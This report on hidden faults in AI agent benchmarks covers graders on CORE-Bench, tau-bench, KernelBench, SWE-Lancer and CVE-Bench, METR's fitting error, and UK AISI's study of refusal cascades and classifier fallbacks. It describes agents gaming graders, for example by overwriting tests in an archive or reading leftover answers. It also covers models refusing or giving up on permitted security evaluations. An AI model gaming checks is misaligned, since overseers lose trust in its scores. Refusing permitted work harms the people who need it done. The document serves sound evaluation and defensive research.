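In December, the 36-point gap between the scaffolds seemed to be due to Claude Code, and Kapoor suggested that Anthropic might have tuned the model to work well with it. On v1.1 the gap is 8 points, or three tasks out of 39. Some of the original gap may have come from the tasks and the grading, but the two gaps aren't directly comparable because many tasks changed and the two v1.1 runs used different reasoning settings. Scaffolds clearly still matter, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower with CORE-Agent than with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent.

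Nadgir and colleagues also built a set of tasks from fields such as physics and engineering. Their first review left 24 tasks after cuts, edits and additions. They then ran more agents, read the failures, and removed another five tasks after finding errors the review had missed. They note that some faults appear only in particular runs, and that a search finds only the behaviour someone specified.

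### False fails on HCAST, OSWorld and AARRI-Bench

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, tests them on HCAST, a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. It reports results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Kirgis and colleagues, who cite a 2025 METR announcement, a scoring bug caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on HCAST to be underestimated by 16%.

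They give no score from before or after the correction, and they do not say whether the 16% is a change in success rate or time horizon, or whether it is relative or in percentage points. The seriousness of the bug depends on which is meant. A change of 16 points in success rate would make it about as large as the CORE-Bench fault. A relative change of 16% in time horizon would be small compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains.

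*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) describes an update to METR's task suite that removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed 53. In 13 of the 53, METR revised only its estimate of how long a person takes. The other changes and the removals mostly concerned confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to cheat on, and errors in the scoring function.

Before publishing, METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers then decide whether to rescore them, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This review looks for false passes. METR checks for spurious failures mainly beforehand, on a small development set, so a grader that wrongly fails a task in the main set is probably easier to miss.

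A grader can also work at first and later stop working. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, and some of its graders check for specific elements in the code of live websites. Changes to those websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the estimate holds only if the agent would otherwise have solved all 13.

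Grading becomes harder still when the right response is to object. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents AARRI-Bench, a set of 82 research tasks. One category tests whether an agent can disagree with its instructions or recognise a dead end in research. A test script decides whether the agent passes each task. If a script checks for particular words, it will fail an agent that correctly objects in other words. The scores in this category are all multiples of one thirteenth, so it appears to contain 13 tasks, and one wrong verdict would change a score by almost 8 percentage points.

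Wang and colleagues score each task 0 or 1. They argue that partial credit for single steps could penalise valid behaviour if the test scripts are incomplete. But incomplete scripts can also make the final score wrong. If a task passes only when ten independent checks all pass, and each check wrongly rejects correct work 2% of the time, the chance that a correct run passes is 0.98^10, or about 82%. The grader therefore fails about 18% of correct runs.

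### Wrong work marked as passed on tau-bench and KernelBench

Tau-bench passes an agent that does nothing on any task whose correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. In these tasks, the simulated customer wants something the company's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent looks up the booking, applies the rules and declines. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are like this. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

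An agent that reads the policy and declines deserves its pass, so airline scores aren't necessarily all 38 points too high. The GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of these tasks by making changes it should not have made, and the grader correctly failed it on those. But the grader passes an agent that did nothing as well as one that understood the rules. It could distinguish the two if it also required the agent to look up the booking and give the customer a reason.

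Tau-bench had a smaller fault in the tasks where the agent has to report a fact. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the grader searches the reply for a piece of text copied from the database, so an agent that prints the entire database passes all of these tasks.

KernelBench tests whether models can write GPU kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics processor. Its grader uses fuzz testing, which means it runs the new kernel and a reference kernel on random inputs and compares the outputs. The inputs are tensors, or arrays of numbers, which can differ in their values, shape and memory layout (the order in which the numbers are stored). KernelBench varied only the values. If every test input had rows of 1,024 numbers stored one after another, a kernel that works only for that form would match the reference every time but return wrong results for rows of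 another length.

Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published collection of generated kernels and found that this gap inflated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. Engineers sometimes write a kernel for one fixed shape on purpose, so the size of the error depends partly on what a correct kernel should handle.

Badly chosen test input values can also hide errors. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so if all the test inputs are negative, a kernel that always returns zero looks correct. An earlier analysis, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that a kernel could also falsely pass KernelBench by reading the correct answers, which stayed in the processor's memory.

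SWE-Lancer, which tests agents on software jobs, had a similar gap. It kept its tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's file system, but anyone can list and overwrite the files in such an archive without the password. An agent could therefore replace each test with one that always passes and score 100%.

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. In one attack, the agent extracts information from a database by sending a query that pauses if a guess is right and timing the reply. The grader searched the database log for SLEEP, the command that produces the pause. But the command can appear in a query without running, and this grading error overstated performance by 32.5 points. In another attack, the agent had to make a website contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this test so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug, and they found that the agents could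 contact the server themselves. False passes on a benchmark like this make a model look more dangerous than it is.

### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires

Zhu and colleagues built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from such cases, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and established software testing practice.

To make tasks valid, developers should state which software versions the agent needs, stop the evaluation if an outside service fails, clear leftover data between tasks and keep the answers out of the agent's reach. They should also freeze the environment when they release the benchmark, which would have protected OSWorld from changes to websites. The checklist recommends writing an automated reference solution for each task and investigating odd results from trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed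 only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

The requirements for graders depend on the method:

- A string match has to accept equivalent wordings and must not reward an agent for listing every possible answer.
- A fuzz test has to vary data types, memory layouts and value ranges, and its inputs have to affect the output.
- A check of the final state has to accept every state that correct work could produce. It should also cover parts of the environment that the agent should have left alone, and the required state should be too complex to reach by a trivial change.
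- If a language model does the grading, developers need evidence that it agrees with people and gives consistent verdicts.

Finally, the checklist covers reporting. Developers should publish their data and code, compare results with suitable baselines, report statistical significance, and estimate how much the scores are affected by any flaws they could not fix. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. None met all the reporting requirements, and in eight cases the developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the benchmark's design.

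The checklist would have caught the tau-bench fault easily, since its rule on trivial changes describes the problem almost exactly. The CORE-Bench fault would have been harder to catch. The benchmark's developers had run every task by hand three times, so they knew that a correct solution existed. But they had based the accepted range on those same runs, which gave no information about correct answers reached in another way. The checklist requires graders to accept equivalent answers, but someone has to think of those answers first, which is difficult before any agent is good enough to produce them. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point to people who would rather build better benchmarks than read transcripts, arguing that even rigorous evaluators cannot foresee everything that agents will do.

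### Whether any success should count

Some people would deny that a shortcut is a false pass. Kirgis and colleagues call this the "a win is a win" principle. On this view, an agent that reaches the required result by an unforeseen route has shown a capability, and evaluators should not dictate how it works. If they are concerned about safety or usefulness in practice, they can test for that separately.

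The objection is a good one against graders that are too strict. Opus 4.5 lost points on CORE-Bench for using correct techniques that the designers had not expected, and a grader that checked only whether the results were correct would have given it those points. Finding a loophole in a test can also take skill.

This argument is much weaker against false passes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that benchmarks are meant to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change to the scaffold or the environment. The do-nothing agent would help none of the airline customers, including the 62% whose requests call for action. A kernel that works for only one shape fails when the shape changes. The shortcuts in CORE-Bench are less clear-cut. Copying a number from an old output file is fine for someone who only wants the number, but it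 doesn't show whether the code still produces that number, which is what CORE-Bench is supposed to test.

Shortcuts do not seem to have inflated the strongest agents' scores on CORE-Bench by much. After Nadgir and colleagues removed the shortcuts, the best agent scored 100% and the next four scored 97.4%. Two agents also solved all 19 tasks from the other fields. These agents could evidently reproduce papers, whether or not they had sometimes used the shortcuts, but nobody could have known that from the original scores.

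### METR's March 2026 correction

A benchmark can also publish a wrong result when every verdict is right. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the calculation that turns passes and failures into a time horizon. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The software should choose the *h* and β that make the observed results most probable, which means maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood. Until March it maximised this instead:

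10 × log-likelihood − β²

The last term penalises steep curves. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are common in machine learning because they can stop a model from fitting noise. METR concluded that pulling the slope towards zero was not well justified here. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow.

A shallow curve moves the horizon in opposite directions for strong and weak models. Rearranging the formula for a task of length *t* on which the model succeeds with probability *p* gives

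log *h* = log *t* + (1/β) × log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If a strong model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 9 hours when β = 1. If β drops to 0.9 and the fit still matches that 90%, the horizon becomes about 11.5 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. A real fit uses tasks of many lengths, but METR reports the same pattern. The penalty had lengthened the horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so it made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

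METR fixed the mistake by raising the factor from 10 to 100,000, which made the penalty negligible. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Those of earlier models changed less, but their 80% horizons (the task lengths at which they succeed 80% of the time) changed more.

With the corrected curve, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had failed, its horizon fell to 9 hours. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. A grader that wrongly failed a strong model on some short tasks could therefore raise its 50% horizon, whereas on an ordinary benchmark a false fail always lowers the score.

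Someone reading the transcripts of those short tasks could find such a false fail. But reading all of the roughly 1,000 runs in one of METR's evaluations would not have revealed the penalty, because it entered the calculation only after the runs had been graded. The published horizons looked plausible too, since a 20% change lies well within METR's confidence intervals. Finding the mistake required examining the calculation itself, for example by refitting the curve without the penalty. Another check is to generate artificial results from a known horizon and see whether the software recovers it, much as a reference solution tests a grader. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can run both checks.

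## Refusals counted as inability: the UK AI Security Institute's review of 6,390 transcripts, 2025

METR's penalty term left no trace in the transcripts. Refusals are obvious in transcripts, but the score does not distinguish them from wrong answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes how the institute found this problem in its own cybersecurity tests.

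The tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system or take a program apart to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. UK AISI ran nine models on 71 of these tasks, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. Two developers released the models between February 2024 and May 2025. UK AISI labelled them A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, numbered from oldest to newest.

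Each agent had five tools: Python, a command line, two programs for analysing compiled software, and a tool for submitting a flag. It could submit any number of flags. A run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, the conversation exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in), or the model had used 2.5 million tokens.

The main result, pass@10, gave no reason to look for a bug. It is the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten runs, and it rose steadily with release date. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks, two to four times as many as the models from early 2024.

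### From a few failed runs to message counts

UK AISI began by reading failed runs from ten tasks by hand, looking for signs of bugs and under-elicitation. Models B4 and B5 refused some tasks outright or ran into policy warnings from their developer. A1, B2 and B3 worked on some tasks for a while and then stopped trying. Other failures looked more like a lack of ability. For example, A4 kept switching between approaches and B1 repeated itself.

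Reading a small sample could not show how common any of this was, so the team counted messages across the transcripts. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 were mostly successes. Fewer than two messages from the model would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, but no transcript had so few. About 30% of B4's transcripts had around 800 messages, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

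The next check was the share of a model's messages that contain a tool call, which should be close to 100% because the scaffold told the model to call a tool at every step. The share was below 75% for B1, B2 and B3, but almost 100% for B4. B4 had typed most of its refusals into the submit tool, and each of them counted as a tool call, so this check would have missed the problem.

The problem became visible again when the team counted the calls to each tool separately. B4 had called the submit tool, which only checks whether a flag is correct, 60,000 times in 710 runs, or about 85 times per run. The team also plotted one failed run for each of ten tasks that no model had solved. On seven of them, B4 hardly used Python or the command line.

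A keyword search found one stock refusal sentence in 30% of B4's transcripts, the same share the message counts had suggested. The search would miss refusals worded differently, so 30% is a minimum. A second language model then labelled messages from a subset of runs. The labels confirmed B4's refusals and showed that A1 also refused occasionally.

### How one refusal became 800 messages

B4's long runs are refusal cascades, which the scaffold's rules explain. The model refused the task but entered its refusal in the submit tool. The tool compared the refusal with the flag, found no match and marked it incorrect. The scaffold returned this result to the model and required another response, and the model refused again.

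A refusal in ordinary text leads to much the same loop. If a message contains no tool call, the scaffold adds a line such as "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". This helps when a model has forgotten to call a tool, but the scaffold also adds the line when the model has refused.

Each turn of B4's loop probably added three messages (the submission, the tool's output and the scaffold's reply), so 800 messages would contain about 267 turns. If 95% of the turns in 213 runs (30% of 710) were refusals, there would be about 54,000 refusals, close to the 60,000 submissions in the logs.

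It may seem odd that one-line refusals could use up 2.5 million tokens, but the model receives the whole conversation again at every step. If each turn adds 70 tokens, the 267th request is about 19,000 tokens long, and all 267 requests together come to 2.5 million. (This assumes that the limit covered what the model read as well as what it wrote.)

A cap on submissions, such as the limit of three per run in *Beyond Success Rate*, would have stopped most of these runs early. It would not have made the score more accurate, because a run that ends after three refusals still counts as a failure.

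### Models that gave up and settings that did little

The soft refusals were harder to identify. A1, B2 and B3 claimed that a task was impossible, asked the user for help, told the user what to do next, or summarised their progress without calling a tool. A1 opened one such message with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". B2 ended a session by thanking the user and saying goodbye.

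Models B1, B2 and B3 wrote long messages, with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters, while the other models' medians were 100 or less. On the ten unsolved tasks, their messages tended to get longer as a run went on, and stretches of long messages coincided with gaps in their use of Python and the command line. The labelling model found statements that the task was unsolvable, or that the user should supply information or take over, in 20–60% of the three models' messages.

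A soft refusal is weaker evidence of an invalid run than a hard refusal. A model that tries for an hour and gives up may have reached its limit, and persistence is part of what makes an agent capable. But UK AISI thinks that different system and "continue" prompts might have raised the tool-call rates, in which case some of the failures were due to under-elicitation. A model's stated reason for stopping may also be true. A1 wrote that it could not continue without certain program files, and someone would have to check whether the task provided them before attributing the failure to the model.

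The newest models, A4 and B5, showed almost none of this behaviour on the tasks the labelling model covered. Some of the apparent growth in skill between early 2024 and mid-2025 may therefore reflect greater persistence.

B5 had a different problem: a usage-policy flag appeared in 31% of its transcripts, and 10% contained the stock refusal sentence. The labelling model found almost nothing wrong with B5, but it had read only a few tasks and measured the share of affected messages within each run. One policy flag among several hundred messages barely changes that share, even if it decides the outcome. B5 still solved 55% of the tasks at least once, a score best read as a minimum.

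The team also found that A3 and A4 spent very few tokens on reasoning, the hidden text a model writes before it answers. It had set reasoning to "high" for all models that offered it, with up to 4,096 tokens per message, and B4 and B5 spent about as many tokens on reasoning as on output. Someone who knew only the settings would have reported that A3 and A4 were also tested at high reasoning effort. The setting may not have worked as intended for developer A's models, or the models may have had little need for it. They did write some of their reasoning as comments in their Python scripts.

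### What the refusals may have cost

UK AISI states that B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but that its data can't show whether any model would have solved more tasks. It did not rerun any of the affected tasks, so all of B4's refused runs might have failed anyway. The study also doesn't show which refusals a different prompt, a different scaffold or a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards) would have prevented.

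The possible loss depends on how the refusals are spread over the tasks. If a model solves a task with probability *p* in each run, and runs are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

With *p* = 0.2, pass@10 is 0.89. If the model refuses 30% of its runs at random, its chance of success per run falls to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and pass@10 falls to 0.78. If it instead always refuses the same 30% of tasks and never refuses the others, pass@10 is 0.7 × 0.89, or 0.62. The average pass rate per run is 0.14 in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which happened.

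Ten attempts make up for random refusals quite well on tasks that a model can often solve, but not on hard ones. With *p* = 0.02, random refusals in 30% of runs lower pass@10 from 0.18 to 0.13, a loss of more than a quarter. Hard tasks matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities because they show the limits of a model's abilities.

Some evidence suggests that B4's refusals clustered on particular tasks. If a random 30% of its runs had been refusals, B4 would have had only about a 1% chance of avoiding the command line and Python on seven or more of ten tasks. The evidence isn't strong, because the ten plotted runs came from tasks that no model had solved. A refused run always fails, so a sample of failures contains a higher share of refusals than the full set. If the refusals did cluster, they would have lowered B4's score more than the 30% suggests.

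### A year later: 106 refusals in 117 runs

Refusals had become a much larger problem for security tests by July 2026. *Beyond Success Rate* ran a range of models three times on each of the 39 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before calling any tools and scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and passed the other 11, for a score of 9.4%. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra refused 39 runs and passed 77 of the other 78.

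These conditional pass rates are probably a little too high. The study's scanner also searches for phrases that express inability, and for Cybench the study counts a refusal only if the run failed. A model that tried the task and then wrote "I was unable to find the flag" could therefore be counted as refusing, which would remove a real failure from the remaining runs. Sol averaged 1.4 tool calls per run, so it can't have made a real attempt in many of its 106 refusals. Terra averaged 15.7, so its refusals are more likely to include failed attempts.

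The researchers ran the GPT-5.6 models again after their account passed an identity check at OpenAI. Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although this was not a controlled comparison, since the date and OpenAI's systems may have changed too. Terra rose from 65.8% to 85.5%, but a third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and all three did worse on a separate test of defensive work. Those other changes were small compared with Sol's 78-point gain, and Sol's first score was a badly misleading measure of its hacking ability.

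On the defensive test, which asks an agent to investigate past attacks in security records, Fable 5 refused in only 5 of 93 runs and scored 88.4% of the available points. Endor Labs, a software security company, reports no refusals from Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model's refusal rate on one benchmark will hold on another.

*Beyond Success Rate* also counts technical failures against the model. Six of MiniMax M3's Cybench runs failed because of timeouts and other faults in the connection to its provider, which could have lowered its score by up to 5 percentage points. The paper argues that its score measures the model and provider together, as a customer would experience them. That is reasonable to measure, but the six runs provide no evidence about whether the model can hack.

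### Refusals that change with length or do not last

A model's refusal rate can also change as the conversation gets longer. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. With random text placed after the task, the refusal rate of GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. (The paper is inconsistent about how much less: its abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while its results section says that the rate halved.)

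At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks had also dropped from 80% to 40%, so the model was failing more generally. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. If so, a stock refusal late in a long transcript may be a sign of this general failure, and counting it as inability would be partly right. But random padding is very different from an agent's own working history, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary runs.

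The same paper separates immediate refusals from delayed ones, where the agent starts the task and stops partway. Delayed refusals made up a small share, but they complicate scoring because the agent has shown some of its ability before it stops, and a grader that records only the final state discards that evidence.

In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a second model played a user who reworded a forbidden request whenever the agent refused it. Some agents refused at first but later carried out the forbidden action. This was rare among the strongest models and much more common among weaker ones, although the results are preliminary. By contrast, B4 repeated its refusal hundreds of times in the UK study, but the scaffold never reworded the request there. It only told B4 that its answer was wrong or asked it to carry on.

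Ending a run at the first refusal therefore saves money, but the evaluator may miss that the model would have gone on to do the task. The saving is large. Fable 5's 117 refused runs on Cybench cost $1.64 in total, while each of B4's cascades could use the full 2.5 million tokens. Allowing two or three more prompts before ending the run would probably be a good compromise. An alarm on the refusal rate could then alert someone before the whole evaluation finishes.

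Asif and colleagues also avoid a single pass or fail label. They distinguish refusals of forbidden requests from refusals of permitted ones, and they label runs that ended because of a broken tool or environment "indeterminate". Between 2% and 5% of runs were indeterminate, depending on the model.

### Provider blocks and answers from another model

B5's policy flags came from its provider's detector, a separate check on the model's use. In June 2026, this kind of check became a problem for almost everyone who runs benchmarks, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that screen each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without these safeguards, was not publicly available.

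According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the API returned a refusal for a flagged prompt unless the evaluator had switched on a fallback, which passed the prompt to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps used the fallback automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

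A block can also appear as an empty answer. MemClaw (2026), a software vendor that had models grade one another, received four blank answers out of eighty from Fable 5. The interface reported the calls as successful, and the judges gave the blanks about 1 out of 10. Removing them would have moved Fable 5 to first place. This is one small test on a company's blog, but it is a clear example of a silent failure, because the low score for factual knowledge looked like a lack of knowledge.

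Evaluators chose different ways to score Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a combined index, used the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and published a single blended score. Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of tasks overall and 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With the fallback, Fable 5 scored 53% on that exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8 alone. If Opus 4.8 was as accurate on the diverted questions as on the rest of the exam, it supplied about 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would have stayed ahead without them. In the extreme case where Opus 4.8 answered every diverted question correctly, Fable 5's own share would be 44 points, and its lead could disappear.

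Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports results with the fallback too, but Vals AI also published scores that count every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals this way lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions that Epoch AI used in its comparison of providers, from 93.18% to 55.56% and the rank from 2nd to 94th. Opus 4.8 must therefore have answered at least 37% of the questions. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so someone reading only the index would have missed the drop on GPQA Diamond.

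For the next version, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of tasks in which another model helped, which is enough to calculate a third score for the tasks that Fable 5.1 completed alone. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Sol's first result on Cybench, where there was no fallback.

| Test and model | Fallback answers count | Refusals and fallbacks count as failures | Only tasks without refusal or fallback |
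|---|---|---|---|
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
| Cybench, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 9.4% | 100% |

On SRE Bench, other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, and the three rules give results that differ by a factor of four. All three results are calculated correctly, but the 41.8% comes from only 67 tasks. The classifiers selected those tasks by topic, so they may well have been easier than the rest.

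Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), states that 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, so the scores of those runs don't measure either model alone. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those with a switch, for a combined 22.0%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. If those were the tasks with a switch, the combined rate would be 21.0%, so the evaluators must have defined or weighted the groups in some other way.

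If the classifiers block every task, the model's own performance can't be measured. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this happened to Fable 5 on ProgramBench, where Mythos 5 scored 84–93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79–88%. With the fallback to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would get that model's score. It would get zero without the fallback, and no score if blocked tasks were left out.

Developers can avoid the problem by testing with and without safeguards. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because its classifiers hand those tasks over to Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. The Opus 4.8 system card also gives both kinds of result. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on cybersecurity when tested without safeguards, but the two were about level with safeguards on, so an outside evaluator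 with ordinary access would have seen little or no progress.

Safeguards also change after release. Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 and brought it back with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Mercor, a company that runs its own benchmarks, then measured a score of 54.8% on its software engineering test, roughly 10 points lower than in June. The model's name had stayed the same, so anyone comparing the two scores would need to know about the classifier.

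The published rates are hard to compare over time because they use different units. Anthropic said the fallback would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis found that it affected 8% of tasks in June, and in September it reported that other models had produced about 4% of the output tokens for Fable 5.1. A session can contain many tasks, and a blocked task may need few tokens, so these figures don't show whether blocks became rarer.

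### Whether a refusal should count as a failure

The case for counting refusals as failures is that they are no use to users. A company that needs its servers repaired gains nothing from an agent that could do the work but declines. JMed48k's reason, that a model should not gain by skipping hard questions, supports the same rule. A blended score is also fair for users when the fallback is part of the product, because customers with the fallback receive Opus 4.8's answer. Customers who call the API without the fallback receive no answer, so the lower score is right for them.

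This reasoning fails when the aim is to find out what a model can do, and especially how dangerous it could be. An attacker may reword the request, use a jailbreak or get access to a less restricted version. Sol's score suggests that an identity check can be enough to remove most refusals. Counting a refusal as inability then makes the model look safer than it is. UK AISI took this view of B4 when it concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never attempted.

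*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without classifiers describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them describes a system that keeps changing. Both points are true, but they matter mainly to someone who wants one score for every purpose. Risk assessors need the score without classifiers because it shows what would be possible if the safeguards failed, while buyers need the score with classifiers and the date of the test.

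Leaving refused runs out of the average is not a good substitute for testing without safeguards. It would have given Sol a score of 100% on Cybench, but Sol scored 87.2% once it attempted more of the challenges. As on HAL, the excluded runs may differ from the rest. An evaluator who can't remove the refusals can at least give a range, like the one for the problems that OpenAI omitted from SWE-bench Verified. Sol's range would be 9.4% to 100%, which is too wide to be of much use but accurately reflects what those 117 runs showed about its ability.

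UK AISI recommends that evaluators publish the results of their integrity checks alongside their scores. For refusals, evaluators need to report only a few counts: passes, failures, refusals by the model, blocks by the provider and runs in which another model helped. Readers can then apply whichever scoring rule suits their purpose. Vals AI's count of 195 assisted tasks lets them do this for Fable 5.1.

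## Reading by hand and scanning by model: transcript review in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI's team had no fixed plan when it found B4's refusals. It read some failed runs, counted messages, and tried other counts until the cause was clear. Two papers from 2026 turn this kind of work into a procedure. The steps in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) are to define the purpose, build a database of transcripts, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate the scanner, and use the results. Kirgis and colleagues give four principles: an evaluator should choose which kind of validity to test, confirm that the transcripts are complete, check the scanner's labels against human ones, and relate the labels to the scores.

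The two papers agree on most points, but four people worked on both, so the agreement is weak evidence that the advice is right. Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that much of what evaluators know about the subject comes from informal experiments and anecdotes.

### Choosing what to test

Kirgis and colleagues separate three things an evaluator may want to know: whether the score reflects the agent's ability (internal validity), whether that ability carries over to real use (external validity), and whether the agent did something harmful along the way (safety).

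Silent failures mostly threaten internal validity, but a correct score can still mislead. On TAU-bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues looked for runs in which the simulated customer talked the agent into a refund, credit or upgrade that the airline's policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often, a difference that would matter to an airline choosing between them. Scores can also hide safety problems, because an agent that fails due to a syntax error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a code repository both score zero.

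The aim determines how accurate the scanner has to be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a fault, and a scanner finds 95 of them but also flags 2% of the other 9,900. It flags 293 transcripts in total, and 198 of them are false alarms. If the aim is to show that agents sometimes delete databases, this scanner is good enough, because someone can read all 293 and confirm the real cases. If the aim is to measure how common the fault is, the raw count gives 2.9% instead of 1%.

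### What the transcript has to contain

A reviewer can't decide whether an agent broke a rule without seeing all the rules, which can be hard to collect because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each supply some of the instructions. Kirgis and colleagues report that missing instructions often prevent a successful review. They also want the record to include what the grader received, the rule it applied and its verdict. Such a record would have quickly exposed the fault in HAL's airline tasks, where about half of the general-purpose scaffold's runs never reached the grader.

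Reviewers also need to see tool outputs. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. A transcript with only the model's messages would leave out these errors.

Before starting, Dubois and colleagues put the transcripts into a common format, removed empty and incomplete runs, and checked that every model had the same number of runs on each evaluation. Removing incomplete runs makes sense for a study of model behaviour, but someone looking for silent failures should count and inspect those runs first, because a run that ended too early may be evidence of such a failure.

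### How many transcripts to read

If a share *r* of transcripts contains a fault and someone reads *n* of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one affected transcript is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

For this chance to reach 95%, *n* must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − *r*).

| Share of transcripts affected | Random transcripts to read |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

An evening's reading would therefore probably have found B4's refusals, which affected at least 30% of its runs, but it would miss most rare faults. By the same formula, someone who reads 59 random transcripts and finds no sign of a fault can be fairly confident that it affects less than 5% of runs, but not that it is absent.

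These figures assume that the reader recognises the fault every time it appears. A reader who notices it only half the time needs 119 transcripts instead of 59 for a fault that affects 5% of transcripts.

The number of transcripts a reader needs also depends on how faults are spread across tasks. If one task in a benchmark of 50 has a wrong reference answer and each task is run ten times, the fault affects 2% of the 500 transcripts. Someone picking transcripts at random needs to read about 130 for a 95% chance of seeing it. (The formula gives 149 because it assumes an unlimited supply of transcripts.) Reading one run of every task takes only 50 transcripts and is certain to include the faulty task.

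Readers can also choose transcripts that look suspicious. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, passes that took surprisingly few steps, tasks where repeated runs gave different results, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. For long transcripts, reading the beginning and end, or a few messages around an interesting moment, can be enough. Choosing suspicious runs finds faults faster than reading at random, but it can't show how common a fault is.

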